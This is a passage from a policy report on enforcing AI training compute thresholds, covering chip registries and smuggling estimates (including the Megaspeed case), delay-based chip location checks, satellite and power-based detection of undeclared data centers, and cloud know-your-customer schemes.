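Researchers using public information have fallen far short of 98.5%. They have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to an owner, but have located only 15% of the total in particular facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the search covered only large facilities and that a fuller one could find more. They expect further work could identify the owners of many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit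 on the size of a hidden cluster.

They give no overall probability of detection, because that would depend on what intelligence agencies can do. They conclude that officials could probably find most unconcealed sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. They can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also found that eight proposals for international agreements pay more attention to controlling known chips than to finding unknown ones. Inspectors who can't find hidden sites can monitor only the computing that developers choose to show them.

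A developer can make a hidden site less conspicuous by using fewer chips, but training then takes longer, which gives employees, suppliers and power companies much more time to notice the site. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, while 10,000 would need nearly ten months. If officials had a 5% chance of noticing the smaller site in any month, they would have about a 40% chance of finding it before the run ended.

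## Tracking AI chips

A developer needs thousands of AI chips for a large training run, even a hidden one. A chip registry would list each chip's owner and location, so officials could look for large collections of chips that don't match any declared project. The United States already tries to track chips to keep them out of China. That effort is the best available evidence of how well tracking works, and so far large numbers of chips have gone missing.

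### How many chips a training run needs

A chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100, performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second if it runs at 40% of full speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 3.1 × 10^21 operations. New York's threshold therefore requires

10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips,

and the EU's threshold of 10^25 requires about 3,200.

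The number of chips needed depends on their type. On paper, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so about 14,000 of them could do the larger run. A registry therefore has to record the model of each chip as well as the number of chips. Researchers usually convert chip counts into H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Between 12 and 16 million were probably operating, since buyers need time to install them. A 90-day run at New York's threshold would use 0.16% of the 20 million. If a worldwide registry lost track of 1%, the missing chips would equal 200,000 H100s, enough for six such runs at once or about 60 at the EU's threshold. A developer would still have to gather the missing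 chips in one place or link them over a network.

Public estimates are far too coarse to reveal a gap of this size. In most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Even for OpenAI, which has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The width of that range is 29 times what the larger run needs. Only records of individual chips could show that 32,000 were missing.

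The task also gets harder as the number of chips grows. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on pace to have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. The same run would then occupy 0.016% of them. That share does not account for improvements in training methods, which also make a fixed threshold less meaningful.

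### From factory to disposal

AI chips are easiest to track at the start of the supply chain, when few companies handle them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of them, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* states that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Other companies then build the chips into servers. The servers go to data center owners, who may rent them out or eventually sell them.

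| Step | What a registry would record | Where the record can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and packaging | Designer, model, and an identity number for each chip | A front company can place the order |
| Server assembly | Which chips are in which server | Staff can divert finished servers |
| First sale | Buyer, parent company, delivery address | The buyer may be an intermediary |
| Installation | Data center and date | Chips can sit in storage for months |
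| Rental | Large customers | The owner stays the same, so sales records show nothing |
| Resale | New owner and location | Small dealers may keep poor records or none |
| Disposal | Proof of destruction | The owner can report a working chip as scrap |

Tracking can fail at the first step. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, now regulates the factories directly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that manufacturers and packaging companies need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US government recognizes the designer as "approved" or "authorized".

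First sales are fairly easy to cover because there are few large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other 29% is still about 5.8 million H100 equivalents, enough for 180 simultaneous runs at New York's threshold. Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown of who owns the part it labels "Other".

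Ownership is also a poor guide to who is training a model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. A registry of owners would list those chips under xAI, and officials would need the rental contract to connect them with Anthropic.

Resale makes chips harder to track because the original seller no longer knows where they are. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times the chip is resold. That body could be the Commerce Department, the chip designers or an independent third party.

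Records are sparsest for chip disposal. Epoch AI doesn't count retired chips, which is reasonable because they make little difference to a fast-growing total, but they could matter a great deal to a registry. If a company with 640,000 chips falsely reported 5% of them as scrapped, it would still have 32,000 chips that the registry listed as scrapped.

Importing countries can collect some of this information too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare those declarations with exporters' sales records.

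### Estimates of smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The think tank Center for a New American Security expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried (CNAS, 2023). It later estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of China's computing capacity for training.

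CNAS extrapolated its estimate from known cases and warned that it was not a count of confirmed smuggling. Epoch AI's later estimate was 660,000 H100 equivalents, which would be enough for about 20 simultaneous training runs at New York's compute threshold.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on diversions from the legal supply chain and the other on sales within China. The first starts with the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports. The researchers reduced that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000 chips. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, and the researchers mostly assumed that each handled between 204 and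 12,000 chips a year. This method gave about 700,000 chips, and the published figure combines the two estimates.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known. The researchers assume that this share is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known allegations, of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, were all true, the total would be 375,000 if they represented 80% of the smuggling and 3 million if they represented 10%.

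Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the one from CNAS. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI based its method of counting dealers on the CNAS model. The two halves of Epoch AI's estimate also rely on some of the same press reports. Still, it is hard to doubt that a large trade exists. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen described eight networks that journalists interviewed in 2024, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

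### Prosecutions

In the largest US case, the Justice Department indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a company that passed them on. Prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, though Epoch AI reads other passages of the indictment as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. In a much smaller case involving the company Hao Global, a plea deal covered 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list have not been proven in court.

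According to the Supermicro indictment, the intermediary had nowhere to store or use so many servers. If a registry required buyers to declare where they would install their chips, officials could compare each order with the capacity of the buyer's data centers before the servers shipped.

Officials would still have to check that declared chips are on site. Allen warns that smugglers who knew about an inspection in advance have used copied serial numbers to deceive the inspectors. Short-notice visits would help, as would giving each chip an identity that inspectors can verify electronically, since a label is easy to copy.

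### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. Reporters quoted by Epoch AI found that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since its founding in 2023, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference is 50,000 chips, most of them newer than the H100. Epoch AI converts these into about 111,000 H100 equivalents, enough for three training runs at New York's threshold.

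The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Some chips could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody had checked. Epoch AI allows for this by accepting that Megaspeed may have diverted no chips.

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. Exporters now need a license to sell US goods to these companies, and officials will normally refuse it.

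The Commerce Department justified the listing by a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but had brought no charges by late November, NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports. One of the other six listed companies is a unit of Alibaba, which rented much of Megaspeed's hardware. Alibaba calls that listing "erroneous" and says the unit never diverted restricted chips.

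Commentators disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on export controls, argues that it will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because the Commerce Department left out a designation that extends the list to goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the listing means the government will probably refuse a license it might otherwise have granted. The second argument seems right for the most advanced chips, which are the ones that matter for frontier training.

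With a chip registry, the Commerce Department would not have had to ask Nvidia for the sales records. It could have compared purchases with installed chips as soon as Megaspeed filed its declarations, though investigators would still have had to find the 50,000 chips. The department would also have needed to know who controlled the buyer. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, had to piece together the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny.

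### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification could reduce the need for inspectors to visit every site. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × delay / 2.

The division by two accounts for the message travelling out and back. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. If officials can't rule out a faster radio link, they should use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 km per second, which gives 1,500 km.

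Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in mainland China, but it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or parts of Indonesia. If the reply took 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 km away, which is far enough to reach part of China's southern coast. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

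Slow equipment or an indirect cable can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A quick reply from the chip is therefore strong evidence that it is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it has moved. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

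The method relies on the response coming from the right chip. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

A genuine reply can indicate roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats these as separate checks. An unregistered developer could rent a chip that is at its declared address, and only other evidence could reveal what the chip is computing. Distance alone also can't show which building the chip is in. Even with a delay of one millisecond, the chip could be up to 100 km away, and an area that size can contain dozens of data centers.

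Chips that are switched off or disconnected don't reply. Most would have an innocent explanation, such as a repair, a move or a network fault. If 1% of 20 million chips were silent on an average day, officials would have 200,000 to explain. They could ignore short gaps and look for large groups of chips from a single purchase that went silent at about the same time.

Even a rule covering only new chips would reach more than 60% of the world's computing power after a year, if the stock of chips kept growing at its recent rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the total stock, measured by the speed of simple 8-bit calculations, grew 2.6-fold in a year. But the rule would miss the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 unless their owners installed an update, which owners with something to hide presumably wouldn't do.

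### Cost, privacy and security

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that chip tracking had been demonstrated on H100s by May 2026. Critics of mandatory tracking had at first doubted that it was possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called one bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

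IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system that measures delays would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and wants physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. Much of the disagreement may come from what each includes, because inspectors cost more than the messages used to measure delays. CSET expects verification to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks its shortcomings have received too little attention.

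Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds and wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds that the bill's text forbids such features. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, so a clear ban would answer the objection better.

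Measuring delays seems to pose only a modest privacy risk, since it gives an approximate location and doesn't expose the data on the chip. A central list of chips with their owners and addresses would be more sensitive.

### Nvidia's software and the defense bill

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. The announcement came three days before senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the company's compliance with export rules. Nvidia has a financial interest in keeping the customers it would be checking. CSET recommends that an independent, government-certified body run the servers instead, to avoid this kind of conflict of interest.

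The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. A House committee passed a version in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let officials reliably check whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose among methods including location signals and periodic inspections at the buyer's site.

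Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The objection is sound, and it matters most if the department relies on inspections alone. The department could fix this by requiring in its regulations that inspections take place at short notice.

Two related bills would restrict sales more directly. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. A few days earlier, Lau and colleagues had described a revised text as a permanent ban. The bill also aims to prevent Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips.

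By December 4, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defense bill. The final text was not yet public, and Congress had not voted on it. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, and Eastland reports that the three bills had changed little in the negotiations.

The November export rule already limits remote use. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if it will give companies based in China, or in about 20 other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA puts that amount at roughly 750 H100s. A training run at New York's threshold would need more than 40 times as many, so the rule would affect a Chinese customer long before the customer could carry out such a run. Data centers also have to investigate who owns or controls their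 customers, which could expose front companies.

All of these measures leave a large gap for a model registry because they track only chips that leave the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. An American company could lawfully buy 32,000 chips, install them in Texas and train an undeclared model, and the Chip Security Act would not apply.

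To find such a company, lawmakers would have to put a similar duty on domestic owners, though they could exempt small ones. If only owners of more than 1,000 H100 equivalents had to declare their chips, a developer would need chips from more than 30 separate exempt owners to complete the larger run in 90 days without using declared chips. The law would have to count companies under common control as one owner, or the developer could create all of these companies itself.

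## Finding undeclared data centers

An American company that lawfully buys 32,000 AI chips still needs a building with enough power and cooling to run them. Power companies, planning officials and people who study satellite images can notice such a building even if its owner doesn't declare it. The largest AI data centers are very hard to overlook, but a site just big enough for a 90-day training run at New York's threshold uses less electricity than the average known cryptocurrency mine in the United States.

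### How much power the run needs

An Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts, according to a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling roughly double that. At 1.4 kW per chip, the run needs

32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 MW.

Other estimates of power per chip are similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis with 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip, which would lower the total to 38 MW. A run at the EU's threshold, with 3,200 chips, needs only about 4.5 MW.

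Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data center in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, has a capacity of about 946 MW, 21 times the 45 MW that the New York run needs. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a 45 MW site is increasingly small compared with the largest ones.

A 45 MW data center doesn't stand out among other users of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. More efficient chips will make data centers harder to detect by their power use. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in computing per watt. Two years at that rate would cut the power needed for the same computing from 45 MW to about 18 MW.

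### Who can see what

| Trace | Who can observe it | What it shows | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Planning officials, neighbors, satellite analysts | Somebody is building a large hall | Warehouses, factories |
| Grid connection or on-site generation | Power companies, air-quality regulators | The site will use a lot of power | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chip factories |
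| Cooling and waste heat | Satellite and aerial analysts | Equipment inside gives off a lot of heat | Ordinary data centers, large hospitals |
| Purchases of generators, transformers and chillers | Manufacturers and contractors | The buyer is fitting out a site with heavy power or cooling needs | Ordinary data centers, factories, hospitals |
| Staff | Employees, recruiters, contractors | What is inside, if the witness has seen it | Other cloud and software companies |
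| Network links | Telecom companies | The site exchanges data with other places | Offices, ordinary data centers |

Construction is the easiest stage to watch because it changes a large piece of land over many months. Free satellite images with pixels 10 meters wide can show land clearing and new buildings. The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check a company's announcements about a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. According to a press release of April 21, 2025, the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. A finished building is harder to identify. If an analyst sees only trucks and loading areas around it, it is probably a warehouse.

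A power company usually learns of a large site early, because the site needs a substation to connect to the grid. Even data centers that start with their own power plants nearly always connect eventually, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. In the United States, on-site gas turbines and backup diesel generators normally need air-quality permits, which local governments often publish.

In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Outsiders caught the undeclared equipment, but they already knew where the data center was.

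Once a site is running, the power company can also see how its electricity use varies. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's load stays high and flat. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines and smelters also have high, flat loads.

Heat sensors may soon add to this evidence. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters across. The Federation of American Scientists expects such images to show useful detail at data centers but leaves testing this to future research. A hot roof would suggest that the equipment inside is running but would not show what kind it is.

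Suppliers and staff can reveal more than a building's exterior does. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers for their records, since data centers contain many specialized components besides the chips. They also counted the people developers credited for GPT-4 (287), Llama 3 (529) and Gemini (1,254). These counts probably leave out many others who might notice something, such as builders and maintenance workers. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved.

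Network links are the weakest of these traces. During training, most data passes between chips inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the outside traffic as modest and intermittent, so a telecom company would have little reason to suspect a training run.

Secrecy about a data center is weak evidence of wrongdoing. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the data company Cleanview, describes lawful US projects that operate under obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. An official who investigated every unfamiliar owner would spend most of their time on large, well-known companies.

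### Where size stops helping

Cooling equipment is the best outward sign of a data center, but it looks more ordinary at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten examine data centers of three sizes.

A 10 MW data center can fit on about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field, but it typically has large cooling towers on the ground. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have any cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of large towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason to look more closely.

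A 1 MW data center usually has an air-cooled chiller, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of software that recognizes data centers is consistent with this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software identified every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that. They acknowledge that their estimate of the smallest detectable site rests on this one analysis.

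The four missed sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. A run at the EU's threshold would need about 4.5 MW, which falls in that gap. The 45 MW run is well above it, but to find even a site that large, someone must first choose which images to examine, and the software must not flag too many other buildings.

Searching everywhere is also expensive. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so one pass over New York State's roughly 141,000 square kilometers would cost at least $2 million. That pass could still miss the data center, because a developer that operates its model in New York could have trained it anywhere.

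### Epoch AI's map

Epoch AI builds a database of AI data centers from public sources and commercial satellite images, and it is the best open test of how many such sites researchers can locate. The researchers usually begin with a lead, such as a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Sometimes they find other sites along the way. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

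To distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory, the researchers look for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. They then estimate the power available to the computing equipment:

computing power supply = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to almost exactly the same figure.

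Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a site were estimated to have room for 32,000 chips, the real number could easily be anywhere from 23,000 to 45,000. Images alone therefore can't show whether a site could complete the New York run in 90 days.

Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The standard Amazon design causes the opposite problem, because it has no obvious cooling fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

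Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 US sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing power, the share that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Coverage then grew quickly, reaching an estimated 46% by December 3, 2026, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It says that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 99 sites in the database have a total capacity of 20.4 GW. Their average of 206 MW is more than four times what the New York run needs. Some of these sites are groups of buildings, since Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator.

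I think the growth from 15% to 46% is strong evidence that a small team can locate large data centers whose owners aren't hiding them. It is much weaker evidence about secret ones, because most searches began with published information. In the Federation of American Scientists' report, the author, a trained image analyst who worked on Epoch AI's database, doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large sites unless they already knew where to look.

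### How the method works in China

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data center in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to about 170 MW of computing equipment in August 2026. When the researchers saw cars parked outside buildings and colored blurs on the cooling fans, which suggest movement, they concluded that the buildings were operating. Months later, water vapor above some of the towers suggested that one building was still running. They combined images of another building with a local government notice about its completion to estimate that it would open in late December. They could also tell that one of the campus's three zones lacked enough cooling for AI work.

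Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work, which makes a site easier to detect. The Horinger site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and uses 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent, before cooling. A 90-day training run at New York's threshold on the same type of equipment would need about 67 MW, plus cooling.

Horinger shows that the method can work in China without US-style permits. But construction there began with an official ceremony, and the site has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. A secret Chinese project might be smaller still, and researchers would have no ceremony to help them locate it.

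### Inspections and intelligence

An inspector can quickly confirm or rule out a satellite analyst's suspicion that a building houses a large data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the server racks and cooling equipment make such a facility unmistakable from the inside. The proposal compares the power needs of the largest data centers with those of aluminum smelters and desalination plants, and suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data center.

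Visiting every site on a list is practical only if the list is short. Five teams that each visited two sites a week could check all 137 known US cryptocurrency mines in about 14 weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and the same teams would need about two and a half years to visit 1,325. Including data centers below 10 MW would make the list too long for routine visits, so officials would need a more specific reason to choose a site.

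Satellite images and inspections for undeclared sites would only supplement the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose. An owner can weaken most of a site's physical traces by disguising it, but this is likely to cost more and involve more people who could report the site.

National intelligence can help officials choose where to look. A source inside a project, for example, can identify a building that looks ordinary. Agencies can also place sensors near a suspected site to pick up vibration or noise from its machinery. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since the agency must already know roughly where the site is.

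An intelligence agency may refuse to reveal its source in court. Officials could still use a secret tip to choose a site for inspection, but they would probably need other evidence to obtain a warrant and prove a violation.

### Why states are harder to catch

A company that builds a data center needs permits from a local government, electricity from a power company, and workers, who are free to talk to officials. A national regulator can demand records from all of them. A state that hides its own project may control the permits and the power supply, and it can threaten workers who speak out.

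Other countries can still examine satellite images without the state's permission. But the state can keep their aircraft out of its airspace and refuse to admit inspectors. It may have a legitimate reason to refuse. Scher and Thiergart point out that some large data centers run classified government networks, so a state may not want to declare them all even if none is training an AI model.

Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips, and a state might be able to train one model across them. This is one reason they prefer to track chips, although they also recommend monitoring data center construction.

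They are more optimistic about domestic regulation, where focusing on data centers may be enough. One option they describe is a registry of all data centers that use more than about 1 MW, including those without AI chips. Most entries would be unrelated to frontier models, because more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to other work in the 2024 estimate they cite. But the registry would cover even the 4.5 MW site needed for a run at the EU's threshold. Officials could compare it with power companies' customer lists to find undeclared data centers.

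## Checking what known computers are used for

A data center's official record can list the correct owner, address and number of chips while a customer trains an undeclared model there. Officials then know where the hardware is but not who is using it or for what, and they have to find out without reading the code and data of every business that rents a computer. Cloud companies already hold some of this information. When a developer owns its chips, officials would have to rely on sensors and inspections instead.

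### What cloud companies know about their customers

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. The duty would begin at about the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took twice the EU's threshold.

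The cloud company would verify the customer's registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, and ask what the computing was for. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because its funding was unclear or it wanted far more computing than leading models need. To help find undeclared models, the government could also require cloud companies to report any customer above the threshold that isn't in the AI registry.

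Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they have a running count of each customer's use. A customer that used 32,000 chips for 90 days to reach New York's threshold would be billed for roughly 69 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come around days 45 and 72. The company would cut off a customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks.

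The bill doesn't show how hard the chips worked. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed but the cloud company assumed full speed, it would count the same customer as crossing the threshold on day 36. Egan and Heim also note that developing a model can take two to four times the computing of the training run, because developers experiment first. A customer can therefore pass the threshold without training any single model above it.

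*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes what else cloud companies can see.

| Information | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Type of chips and hours used | How much computing the customer bought | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the job looks like training | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
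| Activity of each chip and its memory | The same, in more detail | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Which model the customer is training | Cloud companies normally can't see these |

A customer can also divide its purchases among several companies. If it bought 40% of the threshold amount from each of three companies, it would have 120% in total, but its purchases from any one of them would not reach even the first warning level. Bank customers divided their transactions in the same way when banks had to report those above $10,000, and Congress made the practice a crime.

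Egan and Heim would let cloud companies share information about customers, although antitrust law may restrict this. One option is a cryptographic method that compares two customer lists and reveals only the names on both. It would find a customer that uses the same name at several cloud companies, but would miss one that uses front companies with different names. Cloud companies would therefore still have to check who owns each customer.

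The banking precedent also shows that companies can largely ignore a reporting duty. US banks did so for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

In early 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The customer checks in the export rule of November 2026 also target foreign companies. Neither measure is designed to catch an American company that rents chips in the United States for an undeclared model.

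Even a domestic rule would miss a developer that trains on its own chips, unless the rule also applied to internal use. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep the same records about themselves. Those records would again be the developer's own declarations, so officials would need some way to check them.

### How training differs from inference

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of data through the model, work backward to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and then adjust the weights. Inference involves only the first of these stages. According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, the backward calculation takes about twice as many operations as the first stage, so a developer can't avoid the energy it uses.

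The weight update is the most recognizable part of training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that it produces a brief, deep dip in a chip's power use. They attribute the dip to memory speed, which probably limits how fast the chip can work during the update.

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which takes less power than calculating. This cycle repeats about once a second, and a meter on the whole building can detect it. An inference service's power use has no steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive irregularly and the service keeps regrouping them.

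The chips in a training run also exchange large amounts of data over the network in a repeating pattern, while a service that answers questions mostly sends short pieces of text to its users. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists such communication patterns among the possible signs of frontier training, along with the number of chips and steady use near their peak. Duration is another clue, because a large run occupies the same chips for weeks, whereas demand for inference tends to rise and fall with users' activity.

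None of these signs can show whether a model is registered. Most training is lawful and far below any threshold, so detecting training only gives officials a reason to ask which declared project it belongs to.

### How accurate the tests are

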